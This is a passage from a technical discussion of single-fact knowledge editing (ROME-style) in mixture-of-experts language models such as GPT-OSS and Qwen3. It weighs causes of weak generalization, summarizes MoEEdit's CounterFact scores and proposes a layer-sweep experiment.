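- **The router selects different experts.** Losing one of four active experts removes a quarter of an evenly shared edit, twice as much as in Qwen3, but that alone would probably not explain such a large drop.
- **The same experts receive different keys.** The edit would then deliver only part of the intended change. The projection could make this worse if it removes the stable part of a subject's key and leaves a part that varies with context.
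- **Layer 5 is a poor choice.** Neither paper reports a sweep of layers for GPT-OSS.
- **The prompts are unlike the model's training format.** GPT-OSS was trained for structured conversations, and CounterFact uses plain sentence fragments. But its specificity before editing was 84.5, the same as Qwen3's, so it handles plain prompts without extra text well enough.

An editor can separate the first two by recording the experts and keys at the subject's last token, with and without an unrelated sentence in front. The ratio $\psi_*^\top\psi/\|\psi_*\|^2$, computed from these recordings, is the share of a single unprojected edit that reaches the new prompt. If the share is low because the experts changed, averaging $\psi$ over more prefixes is worth trying. If it is close to 1 and the answer is still wrong, the cause is in later layers or in $v_*$, and a layer sweep is the better next step.

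### What is known about plain ROME on MoE models

Neither paper's main table includes ROME or MEMIT. Maksimov and colleagues derive a direct counterpart of MEMIT for MoE layers, but all the variants they tested use the cross-layer shortcut. No other editor designed for MoE models seems to have appeared since. Therefore, no published score exists for a single ROME edit in one layer with a separate key covariance for each expert.

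The closest result for a single edited layer is MoEEdit on GPT-OSS, with 95.9 for efficacy, 44.1 for generalization and 81.1 for specificity. The available Qwen3 scores come from edits spread over five layers, and editing one layer may not be enough to match them. Both models already contained up to 1,000 other edits. Having many edits made results worse in dense models, so a single edit might do better.

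The missing experiment is a small one that would apply the joint single-fact update to about 100 CounterFact facts at each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the weights after every edit, and then repeat the best layers with 1,000 facts. Editing the same facts in the top-weighted expert alone, and with MoEEdit's projection in place of the covariances, would show which parts of the more complicated methods a single edit needs.
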